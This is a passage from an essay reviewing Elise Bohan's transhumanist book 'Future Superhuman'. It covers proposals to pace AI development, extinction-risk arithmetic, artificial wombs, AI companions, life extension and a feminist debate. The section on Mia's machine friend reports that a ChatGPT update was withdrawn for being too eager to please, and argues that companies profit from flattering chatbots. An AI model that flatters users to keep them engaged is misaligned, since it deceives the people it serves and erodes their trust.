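Since then, many technologists have asked politicians for help. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure"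 not to slow down alone (reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Bohan's argument for technologists does not address that competitive pressure. An executive may fully understand the danger and still keep going, because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and the danger remains. The companies have no way to bind one another to stop, and such constraints usually come from governments.

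Amodei has come to a similar view. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years but that companies must slow the growth of its capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a speed limit, meant to stop AI from improving itself without restraint. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed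 some of its own training.

Amodei shares Bohan's belief that AI is worth building, and he opposes a general pause. Unlike her, he treats the size of the risk as something that builders and governments can change, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Much the same is true of Bohan.

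Some forecasters think Amodei's plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. He doesn't think we are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

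Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, he has an enormous financial interest in how the rules turn out. The same objection applies to Bezos and to Musk, who responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal.

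Bohan's doubts about politicians have some basis. Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But some lawmakers have evidently understood enough of the problem to act on it. Several American states have passed laws on advanced AI, and in September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three of those laws urged the companies to slow down together until safety work catches up.

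Mudford expects any such coordination to fail, because all sorts of people will build all sorts of AI. In that case, one careful company clearly isn't enough. If each of n builders has an independent chance q of making a catastrophically unsafe system, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − q)^n. With q at 5%, ten builders have about a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, and fifty have about 8%. The true odds could be better or worse, because real builders copy one another's methods and mistakes, and safe AI might help to contain unsafe AI.

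The number of builders who matter may still be small. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reed (2026), in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, that agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down. His list includes company heads, the leaders of a couple of countries and potentially people in China, so it doesn't fit Bohan's choice between technologists and politicians. Mudford makes the clever point that if humanity could agree on a single beneficial AI, it could almost certainly solve its other existential problems without one. Irving's estimate weakens this point, because ten people might agree about AI while billions still disagree about fossil fuels.

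Mudford's remaining objection is that people would never hand over control. He says our Palaeolithic brains are excellent at spotting a rival group, and that we would respond with fight, flight or a hostile press campaign. That might be true if machines openly asked to govern, but Bohan's comparison with electricity suggests that people could hand over control less noticeably. Companies already let AI write most of their code, and there was no particular day on which anyone had to surrender anything. People could give up a great deal of control in this way without deciding to, which makes Wilson's question about consent more pressing.

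### "Less than ten years to live"

Bohan seems to have become more worried about the danger of AI soon after the book came out. In her May 2023 essay, *The transhuman era*, she describes looking out of her office window one day in the summer of 2022, thinking about AI, when she shivered and began to cry. "Did I really have less than ten years to live?" she wondered. She had long expected a world full of AI, but had felt protected by "the buffer of a couple of decades".

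That summer was 2022. In April she had told RNZ about radical abundance, and in June Booktopia published an interview in which she said that the proliferation of higher forms of intelligence excited her most. She had said all along that AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to us, and her frightened question was not a forecast. But she had moved the possible date of disaster from roughly the middle of the century to the early 2030s.

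That shorter timetable makes her warnings more urgent and her remedy less convincing. There would be almost no time to enhance anyone, and AI would outweigh the other dangers. At the previous section's illustrative extinction risk of 0.2% a year, all the other threats together add up to about 2% over ten years. Waiting a decade would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than about two percentage points, and someone who fears that AI will kill her within ten years presumably puts that risk above 2%.

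The essay still holds out a hopeful ending, which Griffith Review's summary identifies as "digital immortality", so it doesn't amount to a retraction. But Bohan now describes AI as an omniscient, omnipresent force with intelligence far beyond ours. Superintelligence is central to her story here, though a year earlier she had put it beyond the event horizon in the introduction to *Future Superhuman*.

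## Sex, birth, companionship and longer lives

Bohan's third claim, that the transition will probably be rough, does not depend on anyone building a dangerous AI. She thinks our evolved drives no longer fit the way we live. The textbook example is sugar, which people evolved to crave when it was scarce. Now that it is plentiful, the same craving makes them ill. Bohan sees similar trouble in sex, love and family life. In a passage that Mudford quotes from the book's opening pages, she hopes we will leave behind "the crudest and cruellest vestiges of our evolutionary programming".

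When a human drive doesn't fit a society, Bohan is more interested in changing the body or directing the drive at something new. People usually try to change the society instead, for example by taxing sugar or passing laws against sexual harassment. A Guardian article that Mind Matters (2022) quotes lists what she thinks the end of the century could bring if the transition goes well, including a cure for ageing, babies born outside the womb, virtual children and non-human partners.

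### Babies without pregnancy

Bohan is sure that once artificial wombs work, allowing a fetus to develop outside the body, women will be "clamouring" for them. She expects women to want freedom from pregnancy, childbirth and breastfeeding.

Bohan has a point about the burden of childbearing. By United Nations estimates, about 260,000 women died from pregnancy or childbirth in 2023. But more than nine in ten lived in poorer countries, where ordinary midwives, drugs and blood supplies would have saved most of them. Artificial wombs are complicated machines and would probably reach those countries last. Breastfeeding is an awkward example for her argument, because infant formula made it optional long ago and many women still choose it.

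The technology is also much less advanced than the phrase "artificial womb" suggests. Asimov Press' *To Be Born in a Bag* distinguishes two projects that share the name. Several research groups are trying to keep extremely premature babies (born at or before 28 weeks) alive. At least one group wants to grow an embryo to birth, for now with the stated aim of rescuing extinct or endangered species.

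Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept fetal lambs growing for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, with their umbilical cords connected to a machine that supplied oxygen. If this works in humans, it could save many premature babies and spare others lung damage. The device is a better incubator, but it wouldn't free anyone from pregnancy, since a woman would still carry the fetus for more than half the usual time and then need surgery to transfer it.

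A whole pregnancy outside the body is much harder. Laboratories have kept human embryos alive for about two weeks after fertilisation, when laws or professional rules in many countries have required them to stop. Doctors date a pregnancy from the last menstrual period, so that is about week 4. Hospitals can sometimes save a baby born at 22 weeks. Nobody knows how to replace the 18 weeks in between, which make up 45% of a 40-week pregnancy and are when most of the organs and the placenta form. Better incubators might shorten this gap by a week or two, but researchers would still need a way to replace the rest.

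In August 2025 a Chinese scientist's claim to be developing a "pregnancy robot" went viral, along with suggestions that a prototype might be on sale in 2026. The New World's *The chilling future of pregnancy without women* found the scientist's claims suspect, including one about his doctorate. Scientists had by then tested the mainstream technology on lambs but not on human babies, and the American researchers behind it thought replacing pregnancy altogether was a long way off.

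Bohan's forecast about demand for artificial wombs also looks doubtful. The New World cites a survey in which only one in five people thought that artificial wombs making pregnancy optional would be a positive development, and women were more hostile to the idea than men. But people are poor judges of what they will accept once it exists, as Bohan says about IVF, and a fifth of the public would still be a lot of customers. Some people would have an obvious use for artificial wombs, such as women born without a uterus and male couples who would otherwise hire a surrogate. So she may well be right that the technology would find users, but the survey is evidence against her much stronger claim that people will be "clamouring" for it.

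The columnist at The New World objects that pregnancy is also a relationship. Babies recognise their mother's voice at about 24 weeks in the womb, and the columnist finds it chilling to replace that bond with a machine. But fathers and adoptive parents love their children without having carried them, so pregnancy can't be the only way to form the bond. The radical feminist Andrea Dworkin argued that men in a sexist society would value women even less if they no longer needed them to bear children. But Shulamith Firestone, also a radical feminist, thought women would be truly free only when pregnancy was optional, and Bohan agrees with her.

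Bohan expects all this to happen while birth rates fall and digital minds spread. Artificial wombs would do little to raise the birth rate, because they would spare parents nine months of pregnancy but not the eighteen years of raising a child. If women average 1.4 children, when about 2.1 are needed to keep a population level, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after three generations it is down to about 30%. Digital minds, if they are possible, would need no childhood, and anyone with enough hardware could copy them. On page 251, Bohan predicts a world in which experiences are virtual and reality resembles "a choose your own adventure game". Artificial wombs would be a stopgap in that world, since most new minds wouldn't be born.

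### Mia and her machine friend

Bohan's most detailed picture of ordinary life in the transhuman era is about Mia, an only child whose friend is a virtual-reality descendant of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa learns what Mia likes, shares her interests, keeps her secrets and is always free to play. Mia may keep Alexa into adulthood, change Alexa's gender if she wishes, and take her or him as a life partner. Bohan thinks the advantage is that Alexa will already know Mia intimately and the two will get along smoothly.

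Mudford answers, "Too smooth, I say." He thinks a friend who goes along with everything would be shallow company, and he hopes Mia also has Suzy from next door, who is bound to have ideas of her own. He adds that a machine that can't contradict Mia must fall short of general intelligence.

He's wrong about that last part. A very intelligent system's makers could design it to agree with Mia all day or to argue with her, but they may not want it to argue. A company earns money when customers keep coming back, and flattery is an easy way to bring them back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too eager to please, which suggests that a chatbot can drift towards flattery even when its makers don't want it to.

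A better Alexa creates a different problem for Bohan. If engineers gave Alexa wants of her own, she could sulk, refuse and fall for somebody else. She would be better company, but Mia could no longer decently change Alexa's gender on a whim, and nobody could promise that Alexa would stay. If Alexa has no wants, Mia has spent her life with something like an attentive mirror. The easy relationship that Bohan promises depends on Alexa having nothing at stake. People do love companions that can't argue with them, such as dogs, but dogs have wants of their own.

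In a chapter called "The Future of Sex", Bohan extends the idea to sexbots, robots built for sex. Early versions are already on sale. She cites several studies of their benefits for lonely people and testimonials from owners, many of whom value the robots for more than sex. Testimonials come mostly from satisfied owners, so they are weak evidence about everyone else. Mudford predicts that most people would quickly tire of a partner who is always available and never disagrees. That is also a guess, and it may underrate how much someone who has been alone for ten years would tolerate.

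Better evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness has since appeared. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. It helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long version, the companion continued to help. This supports Bohan, though matching a short conversation with another person is easier than matching a friendship.

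Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the participants would have been better off without one.

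The two results are compatible, because a chatbot could make someone feel better this evening and also make them less likely to phone a friend tomorrow. Loneliness, much like hunger, is unpleasant because it pushes people to get something they need. A companion that stopped the feeling without meeting the need would be fine for somebody who gets enough company elsewhere. Neither study followed a child, or followed anyone for longer than a month, so they can't settle whether Mia would turn out all right.

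Mudford points out that companionship has little to do with Bohan's plan for preventing extinction. Bohan seems to recommend it to relieve the strain of modern life and to make a very long life bearable. She writes that we "need a gram of soma" (p. 227), the drug that keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and suggests that machine companions and virtual entertainment could serve the same purpose until a better world arrives. Mudford finds her better world so disturbing that he would want the relief to continue indefinitely.

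Her comparison with soma is odd. Soma suits the people who run Huxley's society because it keeps his characters from wanting a transition, rather than helping them through one. People absorbed in pleasant simulations are also unlikely to become less short-sighted.

### Longer lives and longer views

Life extension, unlike companionship, serves a purpose in Bohan's survival plan. She wants scientists to treat old age as a disease and look for a cure, because death takes away everything a person values and destroys knowledge that took decades to build up. She also thinks that people who expect to live for centuries will make wiser decisions, because they will be around to suffer the consequences.

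Mudford points out that even a complete cure for ageing wouldn't make anyone immortal, since no material body is infinitely strong. People would still die from accidents, murder and infections. If the yearly risk of death stayed at 0.1%, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, people would live about 1,000 years on average, and nine in ten would survive any given century.

Bohan is right that life expectancy affects how people plan, since it makes sense to invest less in a future you don't expect to see. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually kills in middle age, offers a good way to check this. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and a genetic test can show whether they do. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned they were carriers completed less education and job training than people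 who had faced the same risk.

But preparing for your own career is a different thing from preventing a war. Suppose a purely selfish person discounts the future by 3% for every year of waiting, whether or not they expect to be alive. The weight they give to something T years away is

w(T) = S(T) × 0.97^T,

where S(T) is their chance of living that long. A 40-year-old today has roughly an 80% chance of living another 30 years, so a disaster 30 years away gets a weight of about 32%. Without ageing, the chance of survival rises to 97% and the weight to about 39%. For a disaster 100 years away, the weight rises from zero to about 4%.

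So curing ageing would make only a modest difference over the next few decades, the period that worries Bohan most, because most adults already expect to live through it. Over a century it would make a real difference, but impatience cancels most of the benefit. With no discounting at all, the weight on the distant disaster would be 90%, which would strengthen her case. But curing ageing wouldn't cure impatience, since plenty of people who fully expect to grow old still smoke or fail to save for retirement.

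History also provides a rough check on the claim that longer lives would make people more far-sighted. Life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900. Much of the gain came from saving children, but adults live considerably longer too. If the claim were right, people should already be a good deal more far-sighted than they were in 1900, but Bohan still describes them as myopic.

Caring about the future would not be enough to protect it in any case. Someone who expects to be alive in 2200 has a good reason to want a stable climate, but just as much reason to leave the effort to others, because one person's emissions hardly affect the result, however long they live. Her argument works better for nuclear weapons, since a president who expected to live another 900 years might be a little slower to risk a war. But that president might also stay in power for all that time. Many dictatorships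 have ended only because the dictator died, and when people die, their bad ideas are lost along with their accumulated knowledge.

If expecting a long life makes people plan further ahead, expecting a short one should make them plan less far ahead. By 2023, Bohan was describing her own fear that AI had left her with less than ten years to live.

### Why so few women call themselves transhumanists

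Bohan notes in *Future Superhuman* that women rarely call themselves transhumanists. The explanation, as Harrington (2023) paraphrases it, is that men are typically more abstract, systemic thinkers.

This could be part of the answer, because a modest average difference can produce a big imbalance at the extremes. If men scored half a standard deviation higher than women on some measure of interest in abstract systems, they would outnumber women almost three to one among people two standard deviations above the women's average. But transhumanism also recruited heavily from computing and engineering, where most people were already men, and that would produce the same imbalance even if the sexes thought alike. Some women may also have been put off by a movement full of men planning to abolish pregnancy.

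Harrington says that transhumanist women seem rare because they are so common that nobody notices them. She argues that nearly every adult woman in the developed world accepts that full personhood for women depends on technology that interrupts normal fertility.

The claim that women are transhumanists in practice doesn't quite fit Harrington's own definition. She defines transhumanism as a worldview in which human nature has no special status and using technology to improve on it is "morally necessary". A woman who takes the contraceptive Pill because she doesn't want a baby this year need not believe either of those things. The survey on artificial wombs is a problem for both writers. If women are transhumanists in practice, it is strange that they dislike the idea more than men do. Bohan says women are seldom drawn to transhumanism, which, if true, gives her less reason to expect them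 to clamour for artificial wombs.

### The debate with Harrington

Harrington gave this explanation at UnHerd's event on 19 January 2023, which the magazine also released as a video, *The transhumanism debate* (Harrington and Bohan, 2023). In her opening remarks she joked to Bohan, "Your side already won." She meant that the transhumanist era began with the Pill, which became legal in America in 1960 and in Britain in 1961. In her account, earlier medicine had tried to repair what was wrong with the body, while the Pill interrupted something that was working normally, for the sake of individual freedom.

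The Pill is better evidence for Bohan's claim that the transhuman era has begun than her own examples of smartphones and changing work, because it alters the body itself. But it is a fairly modest beginning, since a woman's fertility usually returns when she stops taking it.

Firestone had hoped that technology would liberate sexuality, but Harrington says it produced a "sexual marketplace" instead, in which the differences between what men and women want are exaggerated and exploited. People at the top do fairly well in it, while poor and trafficked women are bought and sold. She expects a cure for ageing to follow the same pattern, because it will be extremely expensive and may need tissue from people who aren't rich. The fertility industry already buys eggs and rents wombs from women who are not rich or well connected.

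Fairer Disputations' *The Hunger of the Machine* gives the longer version of Harrington's argument. She describes an old dispute between feminists of care, who defended the value of home and family, and feminists of freedom, who demanded entry to the market on equal terms with men. She thinks legal abortion settled the dispute in favour of freedom. The result is what she calls "bio-libertarianism", the belief that we may use any technology to reshape our bodies for the benefit of a self that is separate from them. In her account, industries from fertility clinics to online pornography then profit from this belief.

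Six decades of experience can't separate the Pill's effects from other causes. Prostitution and dowries predate it by thousands of years, and dating apps and free pornography arrived through the internet. The Pill also spread far beyond the rich. It became cheap, and Britain's health service provides it free.

Whether a treatment gets cheaper depends largely on what it is made of. A tablet's price falls when the patent expires, but a treatment that uses someone else's blood, eggs or womb always needs a seller, who will usually be the poorer party. Harrington's warning is therefore convincing for plasma and surrogacy but much less so for an anti-ageing drug. It may even support Bohan on artificial wombs, which could end commercial surrogacy. The New World criticises artificial wombs but concedes that they could eliminate the exploitation of surrogates.

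Bohan replied to Harrington in *Going, Gone*, an essay for the *Feminist Against Progress Symposium* in the journal Fairer Disputations. She calls Harrington "on the money" about many "proximate sources of grief in the modern world", and agrees that a culture of cheap sex and disposable relationships has flourished since women gained freedom from compulsory childbearing. She still describes that freedom as a liberation. The word "proximate" may be a reservation, because biologists use it for the immediate cause of a behaviour and look to evolution for the ultimate one. In her book, Bohan blames our evolved drives, and on that view the Pill and the dating app only made it easier to act on appetites we already had.

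Bohan and Harrington therefore agree on much of the diagnosis, and Harrington doesn't think we can undo the technology. She wants people to resist by defending the powerless and by holding on to the humanist idea of what a person is. "We are our bodies," she writes in *The Hunger of the Machine*. This is a serious objection to moving into a computer, but it is too broad as an objection to everything Bohan wants, because a woman with an artificial hip is as much herself as she was before the operation.

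Harrington's last argument is that transhumanists attack the humanist view of people that their own talk of freedom and dignity depends on. If people are only "ape-brained meatsacks", she asks, what could be wrong with a market in organs, infanticide, or engineering the masses to be docile?

A transhumanist can answer part of this without believing that human nature is sacred. Organ markets exploit people who are desperate for money, and making a population docile takes away its freedom, whatever its members are made of. Infanticide is harder for Bohan to address, because a newborn is sentient but has little yet of the other traits on her list of what should survive the transition. Hughes bases moral status on sentience and consciousness, so he can easily justify protecting the baby. Bohan could do the same, but she would have to rank sentience above the other traits, and then a superhuman's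 greater intelligence would not give it a stronger claim to the future than we have.
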